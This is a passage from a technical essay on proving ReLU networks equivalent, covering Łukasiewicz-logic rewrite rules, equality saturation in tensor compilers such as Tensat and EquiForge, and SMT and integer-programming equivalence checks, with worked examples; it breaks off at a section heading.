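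Nobody knows how common such extra equivalences are in trained networks. In *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) found functions whose weight settings form disconnected pieces, so the weights can't move gradually from one piece to another without changing the function along the way. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) tests randomly initialised networks for equivalences beyond reordering and rescaling, using 5,000 choices of weights for each architecture. These equivalences were less likely in wider networks and more likely in deeper ones.

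### Łukasiewicz logic

The model for a complete set of rules comes from electrical engineering. In 1938 Claude Shannon translated switching circuits into Boolean formulas and showed that two circuits do the same job exactly when the axioms of Boolean algebra turn one formula into the other. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, by Yani Zhang and Helmut Bölcskei, does the same for ReLU networks. It replaces Boolean logic with Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. The logic has three operations:

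| Operation | Definition | As a network | Value at x = 0.7, y = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ⊕ y | min(1, x + y) | 1 − ρ(1 − x − y) | 1 |
| x ⊙ y | max(0, x + y − 1) | ρ(x + y − 1) | 0.3 |
| ¬x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 0.3 |

If x and y can only be 0 or 1, these operations are OR, AND and NOT. A Łukasiewicz formula combines variables and the constants 0 and 1 with these operations, and its truth function gives the formula's value for each assignment of values to the variables.

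Two theorems connect this logic to networks. By McNaughton's theorem (1951), a function from [0, 1]ⁿ to [0, 1] is the truth function of some formula if and only if it is continuous and consists of finitely many linear pieces with integer coefficients. ReLU networks with integer weights and biases compute exactly these functions, as long as their outputs stay between 0 and 1. By Chang's completeness theorem (1958), if two formulas have the same truth function, one can be turned into the other by finitely many applications of a fixed list of axioms, called the MV ("many-valued") axioms.

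The paper sorts the axioms into tiers by how they change a network. Most axioms have a counterpart, omitted here, that swaps ⊕ with ⊙ and 0 with 1.

| Tier | Axioms | Effect on the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Degenerate | x ⊕ ¬x = 1; x ⊕ 1 = 1; x ⊕ 0 = x; ¬(x ⊕ y) = ¬x ⊙ ¬y; ¬¬x = x; ¬0 = 1 | mostly removes constant parts and operations that do nothing |
| 2. Permutation | x ⊕ y = y ⊕ x | reorders neurons within a layer |
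| 3. Deep | x ⊕ (y ⊕ z) = (x ⊕ y) ⊕ z; (x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ y = (y ⊙ ¬x) ⊕ x | rearranges computation across at least three layers |
| 4. Scaling | r(x ⊙ ¬y) = (rx) ⊙ ¬(ry) | rescales the weights around a neuron (rational and real weights only) |

The deep tier is what the single-layer rules lack. In terms of ReLUs, the associative law for ⊙ reads

ρ(x + ρ(y + z − 1) − 1) = ρ(ρ(x + y − 1) + z − 1).

At x = 0.9, y = 0.8 and z = 0.7, the inner neuron gives 0.5 on the left and 0.7 on the right, but both sides come to 0.4. In the other deep axiom, both sides equal the larger of x and y, so the axiom means that max(x, y) = max(y, x).

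The first tier of rules is enough to show that ρ(1 − ρ(1 − x)) equals ρ(x) − ρ(x − 1) on [0, 1], because no inner ReLU switches off on that interval.

### From a network to a formula

The translation algorithm comes from Zhang and Bölcskei (2024), in *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks*. A small network with one input shows how it works:

g(x) = ρ(2x) − 2ρ(2x − 1)

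On [0, 1], this function rises from 0 to 1 at x = ½ and falls back to 0.

1. *Replace each ReLU with clipped ReLUs.* The function σ(t) = min(1, max(0, t)) keeps every value between 0 and 1, as the logic requires. Interval bounds show how large a neuron's input can get. If it never exceeds 2, then ρ(t) = σ(t) + σ(t − 1), and larger bounds need more terms. Here ρ(2x) becomes σ(2x) + σ(2x − 1), while ρ(2x − 1) becomes σ(2x − 1). The whole network is then σ(2x) − σ(2x − 1).
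2. *Translate each clipped neuron into a formula.* If f is the neuron's input and x₁ is a variable with a positive weight, then σ(f) = (σ(f − x₁) ⊕ x₁) ⊙ σ(f − x₁ + 1). This lowers the weight of x₁ by one. The identity σ(f) = ¬σ(1 − f) turns negative weights into positive ones. Repeating these two steps removes all the variables from inside σ. For σ(2x − 1) the first identity gives (σ(x − 1) ⊕ x) ⊙ σ(x), which is x ⊙ x because σ(x − 1) = 0 on this domain. In the same way, σ(2x) becomes x ⊕ x, and the output neuron σ(u − v) becomes u ⊙ ¬v.
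3. *Substitute the formulas into one another.* The result is g(x) = (x ⊕ x) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ x).

At x = 0.7, the network gives 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6. In the formula, x ⊕ x is 1 and x ⊙ x is 0.4, so the result is 1 ⊙ 0.6 = 0.6.

The third step loses the layout of the network. For instance, ρ(ρ(4x − 3) + ρ(2x − 1) − 1) and ρ(3ρ(2x − 1) − 2) have different numbers of neurons, but both compute max(0, 6x − 5). The third step turns each into a chain of six copies of x joined by ⊙, and the two chains differ only in the placement of their brackets. *Complete Identification* therefore stops after the second step and keeps the result as a substitution graph. The graph has the same layers as the clipped network, and each node has a formula whose variables stand for the nodes in the previous layer.

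### Deriving one network from another

Three local operations are enough to turn any substitution graph into any other that represents the same function:

- A *node rewrite* applies an axiom to the formula at one node.
- A *layer collapse* removes a layer by substituting its formulas into the next one.
- A *layer expansion* does the reverse and splits formulas over two layers.

The networks ρ(x₁ − x₂) + ρ(x₂) and ρ(x₂ − x₁) + ρ(x₁) both compute max(x₁, x₂) on the unit square. The graph of the first has x₁ ⊙ ¬x₂ and x₂ in its hidden layer and joins them with ⊕ at the output. Collapsing the hidden layer and reordering the terms leaves a single node with the formula (x₁ ⊙ ¬x₂) ⊕ x₂. The second deep axiom turns this into (x₂ ⊙ ¬x₁) ⊕ x₁. Three small rewrites put the formula into the exact form that extraction would have produced, and expanding it back into two layers gives the graph of the second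 network.

Between the collapse and the expansion, the graph doesn't correspond to a ReLU network with the same layers. A single clipped neuron has only one slope wherever its output is neither 0 nor 1, while max(x₁, x₂) follows x₁ in one half of the square and x₂ in the other. Each intermediate graph still gives a value for every input, so we can check every step, but some steps can't be read as changes to a network.

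The algebra can find simplifications that interval bounds miss. In the network

ρ(ρ(y − x) + ρ(x − y) − 1),

each inner neuron lies between 0 and 1, so interval bounds put the outer neuron's input between −1 and 1 and leave its stability open. As a formula, the network is (¬x ⊙ y) ⊙ (x ⊙ ¬y). Reordering gives (x ⊙ ¬x) ⊙ (y ⊙ ¬y), and x ⊙ ¬x = 0 reduces this to 0. The two inner neurons are never positive at the same time, and the axioms capture that relationship.

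The construction algorithm turns a graph back into a network by reading each clipped neuron's weights and bias from its formula, replacing σ(t) with ρ(t) − ρ(t − 1) where necessary, and merging duplicates. This works only if extraction could have produced each node's formula from a single neuron. The paper proves that extracting a graph from a network and then constructing a network from that graph returns exactly the original network, including its weights.

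### Conditions and extensions

The main theorem says that two networks compute the same function on [0, 1]ⁿ if and only if the MV axioms turn the graph of one into the graph of the other. It covers networks with whole-number weights, one output and output values between 0 and 1. The networks must also be non-degenerate, which means that

- every hidden neuron is positive for some input,
- every hidden neuron is zero for some input,
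- no two neurons in a layer compute the same function of the previous layer, and
- every hidden neuron has at least one non-zero outgoing weight.

The local rules of the previous section remove most neurons that break these conditions, so it makes sense to apply those rules first. Checking the first two conditions exactly can take a lot of computation, since it amounts to deciding which neurons are stable.

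Trained networks rarely have whole-number weights, so the paper extends the theorem to rational weights by adding an operation that divides by a whole number, and to real weights by adding multiplication by any number from 0 to 1. Both extensions rest on existing completeness theorems for the larger logics. With real weights, rescaling the inputs and the output also extends the result from [0, 1]ⁿ to any box with finite sides. For example, the result then covers the interval [−1, 3] for the two networks that cut x off at 0 and 1, whose equality is nontrivial there.

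Another extension restricts inputs to a grid such as 0, ¼, ½, ¾, 1. More networks are equivalent on a grid, so the calculus needs more axioms. With inputs of only 0 and 1, the extra axiom is x ⊕ x = x and the logic becomes Boolean. This axiom fails at x = 0.5, where x ⊕ x is 1. The grid version suits hardware that stores inputs with a fixed number of binary places. None of these theorems accounts for floating-point rounding errors or covers attention, which isn't piecewise linear because it multiplies input-dependent quantities.

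### How long the formulas and derivations get

The formula for a single neuron can be enormous. Zhang and Bölcskei measure length by counting every occurrence of a variable, and show that a neuron whose whole-number weights have absolute values that sum to m needs at most 2ᵐ − 1 occurrences. With weights 3, −2 and 5, that limit is 1,023. Fractional weights have the same problem. In the version for real weights, removing a weight between −1 and 1 takes one step, but each step leaves two smaller formulas to work out. By the same count, a neuron connected to all 784 pixels of an MNIST image could need up to 2⁷⁸⁴ − 1 occurrences. The rational version first splits each neuron into s neurons with whole-number weights, where s is the least common multiple of the denominators. A 32-bit weight near 0.01 is typically a multiple of 2⁻³⁰, which would make s about a billion.

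The length of the formula depends heavily on the network's layout. Feeding g into itself s times gives a sawtooth with 2ˢ linear pieces. A deep network can compute this with s copies of the same few neurons, and its formula has length 4ˢ, or 64 for s = 3. A network with a single hidden layer can compute the same function, but its formula has length on the order of 2 to the power 2ˢ⁺¹, or about 65,000 for s = 3. If we keep the deep network's substitution graph without expanding it, then for s = 3 it is just (x ⊕ x) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ x) applied three times in a row. A person could read that, but only because the network already had this structure.

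Zhang and Bölcskei also generated random one-variable formulas of length 4 to 14, 500 for each length, built networks from them and extracted formulas from the networks. The formulas extracted from deep networks were almost as short as the originals, while those extracted from single-hidden-layer networks for the same functions were much longer. So extraction can recover a short formula if the weights encode one exactly, but because these networks were built from formulas, the experiments do not show whether training ever produces such weights. *Complete Identification* contains no experiments, and I have no comparable result for an ordinary trained network.

 

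Two related papers deal with training. Zhang and Bölcskei (2024), in *Cellular automata, many-valued logic, and deep neural networks*, propose a way to extract a cellular automaton's rule from a network trained on the automaton's history. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that update according to their neighbours' states. The training data determine the function only at the states that cells can take, so two networks that fit the data perfectly may yield different formulas. *Reverse Engineering and Symbolic Knowledge Extraction on Łukasiewicz Fuzzy Logics* (2016) uses neural networks to learn formulas from data, and represents each formula as a network in which each neuron matches a simple logical expression, such as x ⊕ y or ¬x. This restriction makes the network easy to read, but ordinary networks don't satisfy it.

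Little is known about how long derivations are. Chang's theorem guarantees that a derivation is finite, but *Complete Identification* gives no bound on the number of steps. The Boolean case suggests that some derivations must be very long. Deciding whether two Boolean formulas are equivalent is co-NP-complete, and a derivation is a proof of equivalence that a computer can check step by step. If every equivalent pair had a derivation of polynomial length, the complexity classes NP and co-NP would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt.

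### Complete rules without a canonical form

In a complete calculus, some sequence of rewrites connects any two equivalent programs. A canonical form is one that all equivalent programs share, and if directed rules lead to it, they also provide a method for finding the sequence. Boolean logic has both a complete calculus and a canonical form. The standard one is the full disjunctive normal form, which lists every combination of inputs that makes the formula true. A terminating and confluent set of rules brings any Boolean formula into this form. To connect two equivalent formulas, one rewrites both into it and then reverses the steps taken from the second.

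No such rules are known for Łukasiewicz logic. If two formulas are equivalent, completeness guarantees that listing all derivations from the first will eventually produce the second, but if they are not, the search never ends. Known methods can compute canonical forms from the linear pieces of the function, but they discard the network's layered structure and don't produce a chain of axiom applications. *Complete Identification* calls its substitution graphs a normal form, but this fixes only the kind of formula allowed at each node, and one function can have many such graphs.

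Even a canonical form needn't be readable. In Rule 30, a well-known cellular automaton, the next state of a cell depends on its left neighbour a, its own state b and its right neighbour c. It is 1 if a differs from "b or c", which we can write as a XOR (b OR c). The full disjunctive normal form of the same rule is

(a ⊙ ¬b ⊙ ¬c) ⊕ (¬a ⊙ b ⊙ c) ⊕ (¬a ⊙ b ⊙ ¬c) ⊕ (¬a ⊙ ¬b ⊙ c).

The difference grows quickly with more variables. "An odd number of these 20 inputs are 1" is a short sentence, but its full disjunctive normal form has 524,288 terms.

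The axioms don't favour the shorter version, because they are equations and work in both directions. For example, ¬¬x = x can remove a double negation or add one. The axioms also don't introduce names such as XOR, which make the short version of Rule 30 easy to follow. The same problem arises with the larger Jane Street network. Once its redundant neurons are removed and its inputs rescaled, a finite chain of axioms leads from it to the tidiest ReLU network that computes the same function, but the axioms don't indicate which of the many possible steps to take first. A program that searches for a readable equivalent therefore needs a separate measure of which expressions are better, and a way to compare very many of them.

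## How compilers search among equivalent computation graphs

Compilers for neural networks can already compare very many equivalent programs by running time. They take a network's computation graph and look for an equivalent one that runs faster on a particular chip.

### Why the order of rewrites matters

Ordinary rewriting discards each expression as it replaces it, so a small improvement can block a larger one. Compiler engineers call this the phase-ordering problem. *Equality Saturation for Tensor Graph Superoptimization* (Yang, Phothilimthana and colleagues, 2021) introduces it with the expression (a × 2)/2, which a compiler can simplify to a by cancelling the twos. Many compilers also replace x × 2 with x ≪ 1, which shifts the binary digits of x one place to the left and usually takes less time. If the compiler applies that rule first, it gets (a ≪ 1)/2, and the cancelling rule no longer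 applies.

The same thing happens with logic circuits. MAJ returns the value that at least two of its three inputs share, so MAJ(a, b, MAJ(a, c, c)) simplifies to MAJ(a, b, c). But as *Pudding* (2026) points out, applying associativity first gives MAJ(a, c, MAJ(a, b, c)), where neither MAJ has the repeated c that allowed the simplification.

Sometimes the first step towards the best program makes the program worse. *Optimizing DNN Computation with Relaxed Graph Substitutions*, which introduces the optimiser MetaFlow, gives an example from a recurrent network. Here x, y and z are vectors, and all operations work entry by entry.

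| Expression | Operations |
|---|---|
| x·y + (1 − x)·z | 4 |
| x·y + 1·z − x·z | 5 |
| x·y − x·z + z | 4 |
| x·(y − z) + z | 3 |

The deep learning frameworks of the time applied a substitution only if it improved performance, so they would never leave the first row. MetaFlow gives each graph a score, where lower is better, and keeps a queue of graphs. It repeatedly takes the graph with the lowest score, applies every rule to it, and keeps each result that scores less than α times the best graph so far. With α = 1, the search is greedy. If the score is the number of operations, α has to exceed 1.25 for the search to get past the second row. Across five networks, MetaFlow's graphs ran up to 1.6 times as fast as those of existing frameworks.

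MetaFlow's rules were written by hand, which takes a lot of work, as does maintaining them. TensorFlow at one point had 155 such rules in about 53,000 lines of code. *TASO* (Jia, Padon and colleagues, 2019) generates the rules automatically. It builds every graph up to a fixed size, runs them all on the same random inputs and pairs up those with identical outputs. A theorem prover then checks each pair, using 43 hand-written properties of the operators, such as the linearity of convolution. Graphs optimized with these rules ran up to 2.8 times as fast as those of existing frameworks.

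TASO still applied its rules one after another. Yang and colleagues built an optimiser called Tensat, which kept TASO's rules but replaced its search with equality saturation. On a recurrent network called NasRNN, TASO took 177 seconds to find a graph 45% faster than the original, while Tensat took half a second to find one 69% faster.

### Equality saturation on exp(AB + AC)

Equality saturation avoids the ordering problem by adding new expressions without deleting old ones. It stores them in an e-graph, which is made of e-nodes and e-classes. An e-node is an input or an operation, and an e-class is a set of e-nodes with the same value. The arguments of an e-node are e-classes, so one e-node can stand for many expressions. *Unleashing the Power of Equality Saturation for Tensor Program Superoptimization* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses exp(AB + AC) as an example, where A, B and C are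 matrices.

1. *Build the e-graph.* There is one e-node each for A, B, C, AB, AC, the sum and the exponential. Each starts in its own e-class, which makes seven nodes in seven classes.
2. *Add the factored form.* The rule XY + XZ → X(Y + Z) matches the sum. The program creates a class for B + C and puts the product A(B + C) into the same class as AB + AC. The exponential takes that whole class as its argument, so the e-graph now also represents exp(A(B + C)), without a second exponential node. It has nine nodes in eight classes.
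3. *Maintain congruence.* Applying the same operation to equal arguments must give equal results. Suppose the original program had also contained exp(A(B + C)) as a separate expression. Step 2 would have put the arguments of the two exponentials into one class, so the program would merge the exponentials too. A merge like this can make further nodes identical, so the program has to follow the consequences up through the graph.
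4. *Repeat until nothing new appears.* If the rules also include the distributive law and the commutativity of addition, the next round adds AC + AB and C + B. After that, every rule produces only expressions that are already there. The e-graph is saturated, with 11 nodes in eight classes that represent four programs. In larger cases the program usually stops earlier, at a limit on time or on the number of nodes.
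5. *Extract a program.* Starting from the class of the final result, choose one node from each class that the program needs, so that the total cost is as low as possible.

Four programs are easy to list individually, but if a larger program contained ten such expressions with different matrices, joined by operations that no rule affects, there would be 4¹⁰, or about a million, equivalent programs. The e-graph would need little more than 110 nodes to represent them all.

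An e-graph can use rules that would never terminate in ordinary rewriting. Rewriting u + v as v + u adds one node, and swapping back adds nothing. The rule a → a·1 adds a node that has its own equivalence class as an argument. This cycle lets a finite e-graph represent infinitely many expressions.

The choice between programs depends entirely on the cost function, because the first four steps don't rank them. In the next table, A contains data, and B and C are weight matrices.

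| Cost function | exp(AB + AC) | exp(A(B + C)) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for each matrix product, 1 for any other operation | 22 | **12** |
| 1 for each operation, plus 5 for adding two weight matrices | **4** | 8 |

The first roughly approximates running time and favours the factored form, which has one matrix product instead of two. The second might suit a reader who already understands B and C separately and would have to analyse B + C from scratch.

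Finding the fastest program can be difficult. The simplest method picks the fastest node in each class separately, but this overlooks the time saved when two parts of a program share a calculation. Yang and colleagues found that this method increased the running time of an image-recognition network called NasNet-A from 17.8 to 22.5 milliseconds. An integer program, which minimises the total running time and counts shared nodes once, reduced the original time to 16.6 milliseconds.

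### How e-graphs outgrow memory

E-graphs save a lot of space, but many useful rule sets still fill any available memory before saturation. Associativity and commutativity are enough to cause this, because together they make every non-empty subset of the terms in a sum a possible partial sum that needs its own class. A sum of n terms therefore needs 2ⁿ − 1 classes, which is about a million for 20 terms, and many neurons have hundreds of inputs. *Associativity and Commutativity in Equality Saturation* (2026) proves that this growth is exponential and reduces it by storing sums as unordered collections, but the worst case remains exponential.

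Some of Tensat's rules add new expressions even faster. One merges any two matrix products that share an input into a single product that also uses that input. With N such products, the first round adds on the order of N² new ones and the second on the order of N⁴. Yang and colleagues therefore apply such rules for only one or two rounds.

If a limit stops rule application before saturation, the order of the rules again affects the result. *Optimizing Tensor Computation Graphs with Equality Saturation and Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2024) shows this with (a × 2)/2. With a good order, the e-graph contains the answer a by size nine, but with a bad order it can reach its limit before a appears. A common remedy is to stop early, extract the best program so far and start a new e-graph from it. This no longer guarantees finding the best program that the rules can reach.

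### Deriving FlashAttention from ordinary attention

EquiForge, an optimiser that Zhan and colleagues presented in September 2026, uses this method with 120 rules. Of these, 21 are ordinary algebra. The others split operations into smaller blocks (tiles), carry a split from one operation to the next, combine several running totals into one loop, or determine where to store results.

These rules are enough to derive programs similar to FlashAttention, a well-known method that human experts designed for computing attention without storing the full table of scores. Attention averages value vectors with softmax weights. The standard calculation first subtracts the maximum score from each score, which doesn't affect the result but keeps the exponentials from getting too large. EquiForge changes this calculation as follows:

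1. An algebraic rule, (X/a)W = (XW)/a, moves the division to the end, so that it happens once instead of once for each weight.
2. A splitting rule divides the earlier positions into tiles. Each tile has its own maximum, total weight and weighted sum.
3. A repair rule combines the tiles in one pass. The weights depend on the overall maximum, which isn't known until the last tile. Whenever the running maximum rises from s to s′, the program multiplies the total weight and the weighted sum so far by exp(s − s′).
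4. Further rules carry the tiling through the remaining operations, so the whole calculation runs one tile at a time.

Suppose two tiles hold one position each, with scores 2 and 5 and values 10 and 20. After the first tile, the maximum is 2, the total weight is 1 and the weighted sum is 10. The second tile raises the maximum to 5, so the program multiplies the total weight and the weighted sum by exp(−3) ≈ 0.0498, then adds 1 to the weight and 20 to the sum. The result is 20.498 / 1.0498 ≈ 19.53, the same as in the standard calculation.

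EquiForge outperformed the fastest available alternative in 18 of 21 tests on network components other than attention. The average speedup over all 21 tests was 1.32 times, and the maximum was 2.74 times. Its attention programs ran up to 1.87 times as fast as FlashAttention when generating one token at a time, but were 3 to 6% slower when processing a whole prompt.

In one test, the e-graph for prompt processing had about 65,000 nodes and took 29 minutes to build. Extraction is also slow, because EquiForge extracts many candidate programs, ranks them by estimated speed and times the best ones on the hardware, instead of relying on a simple cost function. Many candidates differ only trivially, such as AB + AC and AC + AB, and EquiForge detects these duplicates while the programs are still incomplete. For example, if a partial program is a sum of two unfinished parts, P + Q and Q + P will lead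 to the same candidates, so EquiForge drops one of them. Compared with removing duplicates at the end, this reduced the number of partial programs to explore by a factor of 128 to 2,465. In one case, the time fell from 106 seconds to 0.47 seconds.

The algebraic rules assume real-number arithmetic. Zhan and colleagues compared the outputs with PyTorch's to catch rounding problems, allowing a relative error of 1%.

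### Comparison with random search

Nobody had rigorously compared equality saturation with simpler methods until *Rewrite System Showdown* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested it against random search. The random search holds one program at a time and repeatedly applies a randomly chosen rewrite, favoring those that lower the program's cost. Occasionally it ignores cost for a while or restarts. Both methods had the same time limit of a few seconds per problem, but random search used 128 threads and equality saturation used one.

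| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordering a chain of 10 to 1,000 matrix products | both close to optimal up to about 300 matrices, only random search beyond that |
| 35 trigonometric simplifications | each solved 26, but not the same 26 |
| 10 indefinite integrals | both solved 6, only equality saturation 1, only random search 2 |
| 5,786 inequalities from a compiler | both solved 2,298, only equality saturation 361, only random search 184 |
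| Shortening programs for 3D designs | each won on some programs, equality saturation usually by more |

Neither method was better overall. Restarting the e-graph every three rounds kept equality saturation within 1% of the optimum for chains of up to 800 matrices. The paper's introductory example of a matrix chain has an error in it. The faster order is (AB)C, which takes 64 multiplications, and not A(BC), which takes 90.

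Random search uses little memory and can pass through incorrect programs. STOKE, an earlier optimiser for machine code, searched this way, with a penalty for wrong outputs to guide it back to correct programs, and often found completely different implementations. Because the steps in such a search may not preserve equivalence, the final program needs a separate proof that it is equivalent to the original.

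Unsound rules are more dangerous in an e-graph because it doesn't record the direction of a rewrite. Suppose a rule cancels equal factors in a fraction unless they are literally written as 0. It puts (x − x)/(x − x) into the same class as 1, while other rules put it into the same class as 0. The e-graph then treats 0 and 1 as equal, and extraction can return an expression that isn't equivalent to the original. Hong and colleagues had to check for this contradiction and restore an earlier copy of the e-graph when it occurred.

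### Rules that ignore the weights

None of the tensor-graph optimisers described so far uses the values of the weights. Tensat's e-graph represents a weight matrix only by its name and dimensions. Tensat therefore builds the same e-graph and returns the same program for a network trained to recognise birds, one trained to recognise tumours, and one with random weights, if all three have the same architecture.

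The rules these optimisers use rearrange the architecture and leave the learned weights unchanged. For example, EquiForge moves the scaling factors of an RMSNorm past the next weight matrix with the rule (s ⊙ X)W = s ⊙ (XW), where s multiplies each row of X by its own number. Because this holds for every W, the rule is safe to build into a compiler, but we can't learn anything about a particular W from it.

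TASO excludes some rules that hold only for ReLU. Because ReLU often returns 0, many uninteresting pairs of graphs have equal outputs, so the rule generator replaces it with the function x(x + 1) + 1. Applying this function twice doesn't give the same result as applying it once, so the generator can't find the rule ReLU(ReLU(x)) = ReLU(x).

To simplify what a network has learned, we need rules that apply only when the weights meet certain conditions. The rule for merging proportional neurons is one example. Another would replace a large matrix with the product of two thin ones if its rank is low enough. An e-graph can handle such conditions, but it has to include the values of the weights.

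Fu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Q-gym*, did put the numbers in. They worked with quantised networks, in which every weight has one of a few values, such as −0.18, 0 and 0.18. With so few values, many weights are exactly equal, which allows factoring:

ax + by + az + aw = a(x + z + w) + by

Partial sums such as x + z + w can then be shared between neurons. Q-gym uses only the commutative, associative and distributive laws, and its cost function counts a multiplication as 2 and an addition as 1. Fu and colleagues applied it to trained image classifiers, including AlexNet and ResNet-18, with weights quantised to two to four distinct values. On a CPU, the classifiers ran on average 1.77 times as fast as with Intel's standard library. The rewriting is exact for the quantised network, but quantisation had already changed the original function and reduced accuracy by about two percentage points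 on average.

Q-gym applies equality saturation to trained weights, but its purpose was speed, and a person could not read the output. For a convolutional layer with 147,456 weights and three distinct values, Q-gym removed 77% of the operations. That leaves about 67,000 additions and multiplications for each position in the image, written out with the weights as constants. E-graphs for large layers hardly ever saturated, even with a limit of 10 million nodes. The savings also don't depend on anything the network has learned. Q-gym's average reduction of 68.9% comes from layers with randomly drawn weights, which contain many repeated values because there are so few to choose from.

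### E-graphs for shorter and clearer programs

Outside neural networks, several projects use e-graphs to make programs shorter or easier to understand. (Others use them for verification, such as *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks*, from 2025.)

Equality saturation is used in symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of data. The formulas often contain redundant constants. For example, θ₁(θ₂x + θ₃x) has three constants to fit, but one would do. *Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic Regression* (2025) summarises earlier tests on the output of popular programs. In those tests, equality saturation removed almost all the redundant constants, while SymPy, a standard algebra library, sometimes added more.

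Deobfuscation is closer to the problem of reading a network. Malware authors disguise simple calculations by mixing arithmetic with operations on individual bits. For example, x + y is always equal to

(x OR y) + y − ((NOT x) AND y)

With x = 5 and y = 3, this gives 7 + 3 − 2 = 8. Lee, Jeon and Cho (2024), in *Simplifying MBA Expression Using E-Graphs*, ran equality saturation on 3,843 disguised expressions and kept the smallest equivalent it found for each. The method simplified 58% to 98% of the expressions, depending on the dataset. It was faster than the best existing tool, GAMBA, taking 4 seconds instead of 126 on one dataset and 73 instead of 576 on another, but GAMBA simplified more expressions. However, on three of the five datasets, the simplified expressions were still 93 to 95% as long as the originals. Adding more rules wasn't an easy solution, because too many rules made the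 search space larger. *Scrambler* (2026) does the reverse, using e-graphs to obfuscate expressions.

The clearest example of decompilation comes from 3D design. A design file may list five cubes at positions 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Szalinski, one of the tools in Hong and colleagues' comparison, turns this list into a loop that places a cube at position 2i for i from 0 to 4. The loop is shorter and easier to edit, because a single number sets the spacing. The rule that creates the loop applies only when all the parts have the same form at the same time. If each of N parts can take two forms, an e-graph holds both forms of each part and can apply the rule in the second round, whereas a random search without guidance from the cost function needs about 2ᴺ steps. *There and Back Again* (Smith, Sisco and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same approach for recovering loops from descriptions of computer hardware.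 In principle, the approach could also turn the 32 identical periods of the Jane Street network into a loop.

*babble* (2022) uses e-graphs to learn abstractions, which are functions that capture a pattern found in several places. These could supply names, such as XOR, that the axioms of Łukasiewicz logic don't introduce.

All these tools treat shorter as better, which is only roughly true for human readers. In MetaFlow's example, the shortest form was x·(y − z) + z, but the longer x·y + (1 − x)·z shows more clearly that the result is a weighted average of y and z. A flawed cost function can also do more damage when the search is thorough. When Yang and colleagues let Tensat search further on the SqueezeNet network, the estimated cost fell but the chosen graph ran more slowly than before. They could detect this by timing the graph, whereas checking a legibility score would require testing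 people. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes using description length to guide the restructuring of models into simpler parts without changing their function, and gives a condition under which shorter descriptions should also be better explanations.

Nobody seems to have published an attempt to make a trained network more readable with equality saturation. This would probably be harder than deobfuscation. An obfuscated version of x + y has a short equivalent because it was made from one, but a trained network may not have one. Rules that require equal weights would also rarely apply unless the network is quantised.

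## Proving that two networks are equivalent, and what it costs

A readable version of a network can replace the original only if someone proves that both compute the same function. If a tool derived the readable version from the original by sound rules, the list of steps is the proof. Otherwise, as when a person guesses what the network does and writes that as a program, a solver has to compare the two versions directly, which usually takes far more computation.

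### Proof by a chain of rewrites

*Proving Equivalence Between Complex Expressions Using Graph-to-Sequence Neural Models* (Kommrusch, Barollet and Pouchet, 2021) treats the search for a chain of rewrites as path-finding in a graph whose nodes are programs. An edge joins two programs if applying a rule once turns one into the other, and a path between two programs proves them equivalent.

One of their examples starts from the expression

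(A + B)I((a + (b − b))/a)v − Av

where A and B are matrices, I is the identity matrix, a and b are numbers and v is a vector. Ten steps turn it into Bv. They cancel b − b, reduce the fraction to 1 (for a ≠ 0), drop the factors that do nothing, expand (A + B)v and cancel Av. Finding these steps takes a search among more than a hundred rules and many places to apply them. As in the 2020 work by the same researchers, a neural network proposes the steps. It found a valid chain for 93% of 10,000 equivalent pairs, with expressions of up to 50 terms.

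For a trained network, the checker also has to confirm each rule's side condition, such as the stability of a neuron. The computation needed for checking therefore grows with the number of steps and the difficulty of their conditions, and the checker never has to process the whole network at once.

### Turning two networks into one query

A solver can do without the chain. For two networks f and g and a domain D, it answers a single question:

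Is there an input x in D for which |f(x) − g(x)| ≥ ε?

A solver can check whether two networks f and g are approximately equivalent by determining whether any input x makes their outputs differ by at least ε. If there is no such input, the outputs always differ by less than ε. If there is one, the solver usually returns it as a counterexample. For exact equivalence, the condition becomes f(x) ≠ g(x).

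Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, write this query for an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which combines true-or-false logic with arithmetic. Every input and every intermediate value becomes a variable. An affine layer becomes a set of linear equations, and each neuron h = ρ(z) becomes a choice between two cases:

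(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z < 0 and h = 0)

Take f(x) = ρ(x − 0.4) and g(x) = ρ(x − 0.5) on the interval [0, 1], with ε = 0.2. Two neurons with two cases each give four combinations:

| Neuron in f | Neuron in g | Inputs | f(x) − g(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x < 0.4 | 0 |
| on | off | 0.4 ≤ x < 0.5 | x − 0.4, so less than 0.1 |
| on | on | x ≥ 0.5 | 0.1 |
| off | on | none | – |

The difference between the outputs never reaches 0.2, so the query has no solution and the networks are ε-equivalent. With ε = 0.1, the solver could return any x from 0.5 upwards as a counterexample.

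An integer-programming solver needs the same choice as a variable a that can only be 0 or 1. The neuron in f has an input z between −0.4 and 0.6, and four inequalities describe it:

h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ 0.6a
h ≤ z + 0.4(1 − a)

If a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force h = z. If a = 0, the first and third force h = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. The solver can maximise f(x) − g(x) and g(x) − f(x) under these constraints to find the exact largest difference, which is 0.1 here. The numbers 0.4 and 0.6 come from interval bounds. Tighter bounds make the search faster, and a neuron needs no 0-or-1 variable if the bounds show that it is stable.

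A plain SAT solver has only true-or-false variables, so the encoding must also represent every number in bits or list its possible values. This works best when values have a small range, as in quantised networks or the Jane Street network.

In all these encodings, k unstable neurons allow up to 2ᵏ combinations. Solvers rule out large groups of them at once, as with the impossible last row above, but 100 unstable neurons can allow up to about 10³⁰ combinations.

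### How hard the problem is in the worst case

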